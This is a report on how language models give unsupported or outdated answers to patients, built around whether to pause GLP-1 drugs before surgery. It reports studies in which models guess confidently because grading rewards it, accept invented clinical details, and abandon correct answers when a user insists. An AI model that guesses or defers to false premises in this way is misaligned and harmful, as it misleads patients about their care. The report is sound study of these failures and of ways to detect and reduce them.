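# Unsupported and stale answers from language models in patient communication: how they arise and how to detect them

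## What counts as an unsupported or stale answer to a patient

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to messages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them health questions they would once have taken to a doctor or a search engine. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reported that hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from March 2026 in which about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice. Hospitals and clinics also use models to answer patients directly or to help staff answer them.

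Unsupported and stale answers matter especially in patient communication because fluent wording hides both faults, and patients can rarely spot them. An unsupported answer contains at least one claim, meaning a single checkable statement, that is not backed by an approved source, a result from a program the model consulted, or the patient's record. The claim may still be true. An approved source is a document that a named owner has cleared for answering patients, with a version and a review date. A stale answer was once correct but rests on guidance or facts that have since been replaced. DeVerna and colleagues note that a system lacking information about a change in clinical guidance presents the old advice as confidently as settled knowledge.

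### Who sees the answer before the patient does

When a patient asks a general chatbot a question, the exchange stays with the company that runs the service. DeVerna and colleagues point out that consumer chatbots sit outside licensure, malpractice liability, medical-device regulation and institutional review, even when they do work long regarded as a clinician's. They open with the case of a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors heard about the chatbot only after days of treatment, and they never recovered the conversation. So nobody can tell whether the model made up the advice, repeated something about bromide that is true in another context, or gave a warning that the man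 ignored.

General chatbots sometimes have information about the patient. For example, OpenAI's new health section in ChatGPT, which CBS News described in July 2026, lets people share their medical records. Sharing records may fill in missing facts about the patient, but it does not add a clinician's review before the patient reads the answer.

When a health system runs the assistant, it chooses which documents the model may draw on, can connect the model to the patient's record and the appointment system, and decides which questions go to a nurse instead. Usually no person reads an answer before the patient does, though software may inspect it. The health system can store the conversation and is accountable for the service under the existing oversight of clinical care, which DeVerna and colleagues call imperfect.

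A draft reply is a message to a patient that a model writes for a clinician to edit, send or discard. The patient has usually written to a doctor or clinic first. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one in which a person reads every answer before it is sent. How useful that review is depends on whether a busy clinician notices a plausible mistake, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### The example: a weekly injection before surgery

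A patient who injects semaglutide once a week is due to have an operation in two weeks, and she asks whether she should stop the drug first. Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, one of a group of medicines for type 2 diabetes and obesity that imitate a gut hormone. These drugs lower blood sugar, curb appetite and slow the emptying of the stomach. Under anaesthesia, food still in the stomach can come up and enter the lungs (aspiration), and the usual fast before surgery may not be long enough for someone taking these drugs. Her question is common. Newman (2026), in *GLP-1 Era Arrives in the OR*, reports that about one in eight US adults takes such a drug.

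In June 2023 a task force of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) suggested that patients on a weekly drug consider holding it for a week before a planned procedure, and that patients on a daily drug consider skipping it on the day of the procedure (Joshi, Abdelmalak and colleagues, 2023, *American Society of Anesthesiologists Consensus-Based Guidance*). The suggestion applied regardless of the reason for the prescription, the dose or the type of surgery. The task force acknowledged that the evidence was sparse and consisted of several case reports.

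In October 2024, five societies, including the ASA, issued joint guidance titled *Multisociety Clinical Practice Guidance for the Safe Use of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor* (Kindel, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It advises that patients without a raised risk of delayed stomach emptying may continue the drug. It lists five factors that raise the risk: a dose that is still being increased, a higher dose, weekly rather than daily dosing, symptoms such as nausea, vomiting or constipation, and other conditions that slow the gut, such as Parkinson's disease. For a patient at raised risk, the care team weighs pausing the drug against the harm of stopping it, such as high blood sugar in someone with diabetes. The team can also continue the drug and prescribe a liquid diet for at least 24 hours, or adapt the anaesthetic.

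Anesthesiology News' *New Multisociety Guidance* (2025) called this a reversal of the 2023 advice. The default did reverse, but "reversal" is too strong for the rest of the guidance. Kindel and colleagues say that nobody knows how long a pause should be, and suggest that teams who decide on one keep the old interval of one week for weekly drugs. The well-known phrase that "most patients" may continue comes from the American Gastroenterological Association's press release on the guidance, *Most patients can continue GLP-1 anti-obesity drugs before surgery* (2024). The recommendations themselves are more guarded and list weekly dosing as a risk factor, so the patient in the example already has one. A good answer therefore tells her not to assume that she must stop, asks about recent dose changes and stomach symptoms, and advises her to contact her surgical and anaesthesia team early enough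 for them to plan.

Nothing seems to have replaced the 2024 guidance in the United States. Newman, writing for the American College of Surgeons in July 2026, treats it as current. Two reviews from October 2026, *Practical Challenges of Switching and Cross-Titration Between Incretin-Based Therapies* and *Perioperative Risk Assessment and Management in Patients With CKD*, describe the same approach of sorting patients by risk. Other bodies have added their own versions. Under a 2025 consensus led by the Society for Perioperative Assessment and Quality Improvement, patients can keep taking GLP-1 drugs but should fast for longer, according to OR Manager's *New GLP-1 guidance urges longer fasting before anesthesia* (2025).

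Elsewhere, guidance is mixed. Çitilcioğlu and Kaya Özdoğan (2026), in *Perioperative Management of Patients using GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, compare the main documents and find that British and Australian-New Zealand recommendations favour continuing the drugs, while the 2025 European guideline still recommends pausing weekly drugs for at least one week, and up to two weeks in high-risk cases. Whether an answer is stale therefore depends on which body's guidance the patient's hospital follows. The advice to "stop it a week before" can be stale in Chicago but current at a hospital that follows the European guideline.

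The advice could also change again. TopMedTalk's *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Anaesthesia*, an October 2026 interview with the anaesthetist Karim El-Boghdadly, gives early figures from an observational study of about 47,000 cases in some 130 UK hospitals. Around 1 in 70 GLP-1 users regurgitated or aspirated, against about 1 in 800 other patients. The comparison is not adjusted for differences between the groups, and obesity and diabetes can themselves cause stomach and reflux problems. The study also had only some 1,300 GLP-1 users, so 1 in 70 is fewer than twenty events. Still, findings like this lead societies to reopen recommendations, and any service that answers this question has to be ready for a revision.

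### From the question to the sent answer

Suppose the patient sends her question to an assistant run by her hospital, a setting that can involve every step. The software first adds standing instructions to her message and may also add entries from her record, such as her list of medicines.

A general chatbot that does not search the web answers only from the patterns it learned in training, loosely called its memory. These patterns cover a great deal about the subject, but the training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is in early 2024, the training text includes the ASA's advice but not the guidance that followed. A later cutoff helps less than one might expect, because the training text then contains both versions, along with what other people wrote about each.

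The hospital's assistant has more information to draw on. It uses retrieval to find relevant passages in a library of approved sources and gives them to the model before the model answers. The model may also make a tool call, a structured request to another program for a result it can use. One call could fetch the date of the operation from the appointment system, and another could fetch the current dose from the medication record. The model then writes a reply using the question, the instructions, the passages, the tool results and what it learned in training. The reply may not show which of these sources each sentence came from.

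Before the reply goes out, the service may run a support check, which tests whether a given piece of evidence backs a given claim. The check is often run by an automated judge, a language model that grades a language model's answers. If a claim fails, the service can ask for a rewrite, hold the answer back or pass the question to a nurse. In the draft-reply setting, the clinician reads the text at this point.

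Things can go wrong at several places along the way:

- The model guesses, and writes a plausible number of days with nothing behind it.
- The question contains a false premise: the patient asks how many weeks ahead she has to stop, and the reply supplies a number without questioning whether she has to.
- The right passage is missing, either because the library lacks it or because the search did not find it.
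- The library is out of date, and retrieval faithfully delivers the advice of 2023.
- The model keeps the old guidance even though the new text is in front of it.
- A tool call fails, and the model fills in a date or a dose by itself.
- Patient context is missing: the model has no way of knowing that the dose went up last week.

Most of these faults can produce the same instruction to stop the injection a week before surgery, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which fault caused it. This is a large part of why experts recommend different fixes for the same bad answer.

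### Unsupported, false, stale and unsafe

Much of the literature calls bad output hallucination, which DeVerna and colleagues define as fluent, confident output that is factually incorrect or fabricated. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) observes that most evaluations of medical models use a similar definition, which treats all errors as equally severe. Doshi argues that the harm often depends more on whether a patient can act on the words. This report therefore distinguishes four properties of an answer. Unsupported and stale are defined above. A false answer contains a claim that is not true. An unsafe answer could harm a patient who acts on it, through what it says or leaves out.

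An answer can be true but still unsupported. Suppose the hospital's library contains nothing on GLP-1 drugs and surgery, and the assistant correctly tells the patient from memory that many people can now continue them. This answer is unsupported because the service had no way to distinguish it from a lucky guess, and because no document owner will know to correct it when the guidance next changes. A definition this strict also covers harmless remarks that no library would bother to contain, and a service that blocked all of them would be of little use. That affects how strictly a service should act on the label, but the label still marks a real difference in how the service came by its answer.

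A reference supports a claim only if the cited passage backs what the claim asserts, so an answer can include references and still be unsupported. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of chatbots answering patients about long-term conditions. They found that the chatbots performed well on general topics and less well on specialised ones, and that their citations were often unreliable. The studies tested ChatGPT versions up to GPT-4 and other chatbots of that period, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's models, though the same definition of support applies.

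A well-cited claim can still be stale. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in orthopaedics*, published in March 2026, strongly recommends holding weekly drugs for a week before surgery and cites genuine ASA guidance. But the ASA's task force had only asked clinicians to "consider" a pause, and by 2026 the general pause was no longer the US default. An assistant that retrieved this paper would have a recent, professional source for outdated advice, and a support check that compared the answer with the paper would not catch the problem.

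Older documents also stay in circulation. Beam and Hunter Guevara (2023) wrote *Are Serious Anesthesia Risks of Semaglutide and Other GLP-1 Agonists Under-Recognized?* for anaesthetists a year before the joint guidance, and the article remained online with a notice that an update was forthcoming. A human reader sees the notice at once, but software that cuts documents into passages may retrieve a paragraph from further down without it.

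Finally, an accurate answer can be unsafe for the person who asked. Suppose the assistant tells a patient that most people may continue their GLP-1 drug before surgery. The statement is true, current and easy to support. But she moved to a higher dose ten days ago and has been vomiting since, so several of the risks that Kindel and colleagues list apply to her. *Practical Challenges of Switching and Cross-Titration Between Incretin-Based Therapies* warns that raising the dose in the weeks before an operation may put a patient in the period of highest risk, and advises reporting any recent change to the anaesthesia team. The assistant did not ask about her dose or symptoms, and the stale advice to pause the drug might well have been safer for her.

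Unsafe answers of this kind are hard to measure. Doshi proposes scoring an answer by its risky language, such as instructions to stop or increase a medicine, dose figures, or advice on whether to seek care. Each phrase has a weight for its potential harm, and the score divides the weighted count by a term that grows slowly with the length of the answer, so that long replies do not score high merely because they are long. The score does not measure whether the advice is correct. Separating risk from error is useful, but counting phrases cannot detect a dangerous omission, so the reassuring reply to the vomiting patient would probably score low.

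### Five views and three questions of fact

People who build, study and run these services disagree about where to put the main effort. Some think models must learn not to answer when they lack the information, and to state that they lack it. Others want answers to come from approved sources, which a hospital can inspect and update without retraining the model. A related view is that tools should look up changing facts, such as a dose, an appointment or the current version of a guideline, when the patient asks. Some expect errors to get through under any design and want every answer checked before it is sent. Others think the running service must be monitored, because some failures appear only once real patients are using it. A hospital can combine all five approaches, and the disagreement is mostly about which ones it can rely on.

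The case for approved sources depends partly on whether a model given current guidance passes it on correctly. A demanding standard is full incorporation, which requires the response to include every clinically relevant part of a revised recommendation. An answer to the GLP-1 question that kept the permission to continue but omitted the list of risks would fail this standard. If models often fail in this way, the case for approved sources is considerably weaker.

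Another question is whether software checks and clinicians catch the errors. For either kind of check, sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers it lets pass. Staff get false reassurance from a check with low sensitivity and too many false alarms from one with low specificity.

The last question is whether tests before release predict what happens with real patients, who leave out symptoms, misremember doses and ask about the wrong thing. If the tests predict this well, a hospital can largely determine how safe its service is before launch. Otherwise, it can find out only by monitoring the service in use.

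## The view that models must learn when not to answer

Some researchers trace unsupported answers to the way developers train and grade models. A hospital can give a model approved sources, tools and checks, but each of these will sometimes fail. The sources may not cover the patient's drug, or the appointment system may not respond. Whether the model then gives a plausible but unsupported answer or replies that it lacks the information depends largely on its training. This matters most for general chatbots, which often have no such sources, tools or checks.

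*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

### How prediction produces fluent errors

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns patterns such as spelling, grammar and the tone of a doctor's letter because they recur so often. It has much less to learn from when a fact appears only rarely. For example, thousands of documents may contain a sentence of the form "stop the drug so many days before surgery", while the right number for an uncommon drug appears in a single paper. When asked about that drug, the model can still produce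 a sentence of the right form with a plausible number.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, and ask for the two kinds to be separated. A language model can do this job, because it assigns every statement a probability. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is then:

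error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Both corrections are small for isolated facts, because a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and pretraining drives δ towards zero.

The proof considers two kinds of sorting mistake. If an error is sorted as valid, its probability is above the cut-off, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appeared in the pile. If valid statements are sorted as errors, the model has given them very little probability. But a small δ means that the model gives low-probability statements, as a group, about as much total probability as they have in the training text, so most of that probability must go to errors. A model that cannot tell true statements of some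 kind from false ones will therefore also write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

Under the theory, the error rate after pretraining for facts that follow no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once so far to judge how much remains unseen.

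Much of what patients ask about appears often in training text, as capitals do and most people's birthdays do not. Many articles cover semaglutide before surgery, so the theory does not predict that a model will invent the general advice. The theory is more worrying for details, such as how long someone with an unusual gut disorder should pause a rarely used drug. The result also applies only to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a fixed list of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never make anything up. Later training could move a model toward saying "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and the second half of their argument is about why it has not gone far enough.

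### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further on what counts as a good answer, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. The other nine mark "I don't know" as wrong.

Let p be the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its best answer being right. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, answering scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Since p is never negative, guessing never scores worse on average than saying "I don't know".

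Kalai and colleagues propose to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns zero. The expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is larger, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.)

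| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |

Suppose a model is 60% confident that the patient in the example may continue her injections. With the same information about GLP-1 drugs, it should tell her so under the usual grading but decline to answer under the penalty.

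The usual grading, by accuracy alone, can hide large differences in how often models answer wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would score −201 points per hundred questions and the newer model −56, both lower than a program that declined every question.

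In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages a known remedy for errors. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.42 in GPT-5, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject the remedy. When scoring deducted one point for each error, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and also improved the other three models' scores.

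The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model could adjust to the penalty for an error. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, which means they were still answering far too often. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that removing it would produce a suitably cautious medical assistant, because it used trivia questions rather than health questions and changed the scoring and the prompts, not the training.

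Newer models still have this problem. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. That is the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined.

The threshold t is hard to choose for patients. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the real harm it does, which varies with the problem and the user, and patients do not specify a threshold when they ask a question. A hospital could set one in the model's standing instructions, higher for questions about doses than for questions about visiting hours. Even then, scoring "I don't know" as zero ignores the harm that not answering can do, for example to a patient with chest pain. A useful refusal has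 to include where to go for help.

### Agreement with false premises

A patient who asks how many weeks ahead she has to stop her injections assumes that she must stop them. Pretraining favours text that fits what came before it, and most written answers accept the question's assumptions. Later training often relies on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. Mass General Brigham's summary of work on the problem by Chen and colleagues is titled *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*.

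In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York measured how readily models accept a false detail. Physicians designed 300 short clinical cases, each with one invented element, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a sign called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The researchers ran every case through six models three times, once with default settings, once with a short warning added to the prompt, and once with a lower temperature to reduce randomness, which produced 5,400 outputs.

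With default settings, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature did not help, which suggests that the errors were not just due to random sampling. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on GPT-5, found that the newer model adopted the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, the rate was 7.67%.

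The effect of the warning partly supports the training view. A single added instruction cannot teach a model medicine, so GPT-5 must already have been able to treat most of the invented details as doubtful, but by default it did not. However, if one sentence in the standing instructions has this much effect, a hospital may not need to wait for developers to change their training. Every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment could not measure how often a warned model would wrongly challenge a finding that was rare but real.

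These rates may not fully apply to patients. A 2026 review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classifies the 2025 test as unlike real use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. Patients seldom invent laboratory tests, but they do bring false premises in good faith. An outdated premise may be harder for a model to notice than an invented test such as "serum neurostatin", because nothing in the training text supports the invented test, while many respectable documents support the outdated advice to stop semaglutide a week before surgery.

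Later work by the same group partly supports this. According to heise's *Medical False Statements*, the researchers sent 20 models more than 3.4 million queries containing false medical claims. Some of the claims came from social media. Doctors had inserted others, such as advice to soothe the oesophagus with a daily glass of cold milk, into real discharge letters. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the co-senior author Eyal Klang concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. Old guidance has the kind of professional wording that makes these models more likely to accept false claims.

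Pressure from the user has a similar effect. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review of models that read medical images, describes a test in which a confident user insisted on a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in about 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 59%. The most effective trigger was a user posing as a senior physician. These models date from 2025, and patients are not senior physicians, but a patient can easily cite one by writing "my surgeon told me to stop", and the model has no way to check the claim.

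### Training a model to hold back

One remedy is to use the penalty during training as well as in tests. The developer gives the model many questions, including some that it cannot answer, and has it write several replies to each. A grader gives a point for a right reply, nothing for an admission of ignorance and a negative score for an error. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats. The aim is what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, in which the model answers when its chance of being right is above whatever threshold is stated and otherwise declines. A tester can check this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds.

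Models may already have a usable signal of when their answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, co-author Vempala blames later training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If that is right, penalizing errors more heavily than "I don't know" would help preserve the signal.

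When the missing fact is about the patient, a model should often ask for it rather than decline to answer. The assistant in the example cannot know whether her dose went up last week, but it can ask. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory, which judges an answer only by the question as written. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan trained to ask. The model interviews a simulated patient. A grader rewards it for collecting the facts that matter and penalises individual turns that repeat a question or miss a danger. A case moves on to the next stage, such as choosing laboratory tests, only if the earlier stage was good enough.

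Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning on its developer's own test of 303 cases, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above a group of experienced hospital physicians. The physicians' score should be read with caution because the test checks each interview against a list of about 29 items, so a doctor who reaches the answer in ten good questions loses points for the items left out. The simulated patients were also passive by design, because more talkative ones had made the training unstable, although the model had to handle an anxious interruption in a quarter of the training sessions. Real patients change the subject and may stop replying after a few questions.

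Baichuan-M3's third remedy is to check each claim in an answer during training. A small model splits the answer into separate claims. A second model searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources, then labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Refuted and uncertain claims lower the reward.

Dou and colleagues describe two problems with a simple version of this penalty. If the penalty depends on the share of bad claims, the model can lower it by padding the reply with true but useless statements. If the penalty is strict, the model learns to write short, noncommittal replies. To discourage padding, the researchers group claims that repeat each other and give more weight to those central to the reply. To discourage noncommittal replies, they make the penalty depend on a separate usefulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. By their formula, a reply with a usefulness score of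 0.75 receives less than 1% of the penalty, one at 0.85 receives half, and one at 0.95 receives nearly all of it. The model thus learns to be useful first and accurate second. That order may work well for training, but it means that false claims in a mediocre reply are barely penalized.

In the results below, HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations, and the other columns give the share of claims that the checking system refuted or could not settle.

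| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the claim penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the claim penalty | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The penalty roughly halved the refuted claims and lowered usefulness by about one point, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced bad claims about as much but badly damaged the model's medical reasoning, so the gradual design matters. The paper describes Baichuan-M3 as having the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared. That ranking counts uncertain claims at half weight, and GPT-5.2 has a slightly lower rate when only refuted claims are counted.

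These figures probably overstate the improvement. The evaluation uses a more careful version of the same checking system that supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the checker accepts. To save time in training, the system also reuses earlier verdicts for claims that look alike, and the researchers acknowledge that it can confuse claims with slightly different doses, a difference that can be critical for patients. The rates are also per claim, so 2.45% comes to about one refuted claim in a reply with 40 claims.

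Developers' own figures for health errors can look much better than this. ICT&amp;health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reported at the model's launch in 2025 that hallucinations on medical questions had fallen from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5. The same model accepted an invented detail in 65% of runs. The two tests measure different things, and a model can do very well on sound questions while failing on those with a false premise. Neither figure should be assumed to hold for the newer models OpenAI has since released. A later section covers how risk differs between model generations in real conversations.

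### Confident and out of date

The main objection to the training view is that it deals with guessing, and a stale answer need not be a guess. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, but the answer key used to judge them can go out of date. A model whose training text ends in early 2024 may be 95% confident in the old advice to pause weekly semaglutide for a week, even though the guidance changed that October. That confidence is well above a threshold of 0.75, and a test written in early 2024 would have marked the answer correct.

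The theory does not account for this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues assume training text without mistakes and a fixed line between valid statements and errors. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper that builds on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, notes that the earlier framework defines a fact as whatever the source documents can contain. By that definition, the 2023 advice still counts as a fact for as long as the source documents remain.

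The Baichuan-M3 results support the same conclusion. Dou and colleagues compared the refuted claims that remained after training with the model's answers when they probed its knowledge directly. The two agreed in 44.9% of cases, so in those cases the model had accurately reproduced something false it had learned. The researchers conclude that their training mostly keeps the model within what it has learned and adds little new knowledge. This kind of training will therefore not remove outdated information unless the checker catches that claim during training.

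Defenders of the training view reasonably reply that a model can learn to doubt old information. The service can supply today's date, and training can reward the model for considering how fast a subject changes. Suppose the model is 95% confident that a one-week pause was the advice at its knowledge cutoff, and that advice of this kind has a one-in-four chance of changing over the next two years. After two years, its confidence that the advice is still current should be 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is below the threshold, so the model should tell the patient that the guidance may have changed and that her surgical team can confirm the current advice.

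This would be a real improvement, but the one-in-four figure is only an illustration, and a model would have to learn a different figure for each subject. It also cannot tell from its training text which recommendations have changed since that text was written. A discount large enough to catch the GLP-1 revision would also make the model withhold many answers that are still correct. Current models seem far from this cautious, since they rarely choose "I don't know" on guidelines that have changed, as a later section describes.

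Most people who favour better training accept that the model still needs an outside source to give patients current advice. Better training can make answers from memory more accurate, but those answers remain unsupported. Kalai and colleagues add that a source does not solve the training problem, because a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

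## The view that answers should come from approved sources

People who favour approved sources doubt that any model will reproduce every guideline correctly, so they want the model to answer only from a library the hospital has approved. If the library doesn't cover the question, the model should decline to answer and refer the patient to a person.

The main attraction of approved sources is that a hospital can inspect and correct them. A pharmacist can read a two-page handout in a few minutes and correct it the same day, and later answers will then draw on the corrected text. Nobody can read what a model has learned about semaglutide or delete the advice it learned from 2023. When an answer is wrong, the hospital can also find out whether the document was wrong or the model misused it.

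Some evidence suggests that sources help. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI advice on clinical consultations, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Clinical systems with retrieval had the lowest rates. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because these systems can also differ from general chatbots in their underlying model and instructions. Most of the severe errors were omissions. Retrieval can prevent omissions, but it can also cause them, because a model that answers only from the passages it receives will leave out whatever the search missed.

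### How a document becomes an answer

*The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model Virtual* (2025) describes in unusual detail AIVA, an assistant that a Mayo Clinic team built to answer patients' questions after surgery.

The first step is to choose the documents. For AIVA, physicians picked 20 topics that patients often ask about, gathered material from current guidelines, hospital protocols, patient leaflets and journal articles, and turned it into patient handouts. A Hong Kong hospital built a more mixed library for NeuroBot, its chatbot for neurosurgery patients. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Neurosurgery* (Ho, Guan and colleagues, 2025) lists the reference work UpToDate, journals and publications from health organisations, along with questions and answers written by six nurses. Someone has to be responsible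 for keeping each item current, because a nurse's answer about fasting can go out of date just as a guideline can.

Software then splits each document into passages. AIVA's passages are about 500 characters (some 80 words) long and do not overlap. Short passages are easier to match with a question, but splitting can separate a recommendation from its exceptions. In the joint 2024 guidance on GLP-1 drugs, the permission to continue and the list of risk factors could easily end up in different passages. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its healthcare agent service allows much longer passages, up to 2,000 or 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But longer passages also have a drawback, because the note warns that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

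To index the passages, another model converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. AIVA's lists have 768 numbers. The same model converts the patient's question, and the software compares the question q with each passage p by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing.

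AIVA reranks the ten closest passages using a score that also counts matching keywords and gives more weight to rare clinical terms. The model receives the top three, so it writes each answer from roughly 250 words of evidence.

Neither score measures whether a passage is current. "Stop semaglutide one week before surgery" and "most patients can continue semaglutide before surgery" have the same subject and share several words, so both will score well against the patient's question. If she asks how many weeks ahead she has to stop, the first passage may well rank higher, even though it is outdated.

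Another method gives a language model short summaries of the sections and has it pick from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, compared this with the older methods on four US guidelines covering heart disease and diabetes. They had a model write 222 questions from known sections, so they could count how often each method found the right one. Keyword search returned the right section in its top five results for 72.5% of questions, and embeddings did so for 79.7%. Using the summaries, the model deepseek-v4-flash found it for 91.9% while returning about four sections per question. The count is strict, since another section may sometimes have answered the question equally well. But patients' wording is probably harder to match than questions that a model wrote from the guideline text.

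The software then combines the question, the passages and a set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their models to answer only from the sections provided and, if these did not help, to reply, "I couldn't find guidance on this in the loaded guidelines." Models do not always follow such instructions, so AIVA also compares every sentence of the draft with the three passages and screens it for invented numbers and references. AIVA keeps the passages for later audit. Other services show their passages to the patient as citations.

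The last step handles questions the library cannot answer. AIVA has prepared replies that hand high-risk cases over to staff, and it filters out non-medical questions. In simulated tests it reached 98.4% accuracy, counting both correct answers and correct refusals, and it recognised all 30 emergencies and all 120 questions outside its scope. Those 120 questions were all non-medical, so the test did not include the harder case of a reasonable medical question that the 20 topics do not cover.

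### Microsoft's healthcare agent service

Hospitals can use Microsoft's service to build an assistant for their patient portal or app. The hospital connects its own documents or a list of chosen websites, which Microsoft calls customer sources. The software ignores passages that score below a relevance threshold. The default threshold is 0.5, and Microsoft suggests 0.8 or 0.9 for customers who want closer matches. A higher threshold removes more irrelevant passages but also leaves more questions without an answer.

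When the hospital's documents contain no answer, a feature called credible fallback searches sources that Microsoft has selected. Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* lists the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the MSD Manuals as examples. The patient sees the answer with the name of its source, a disclaimer and a way to give feedback. She can also expand the evidence to read the section of the document behind the answer, or the snippet and address of a web page.

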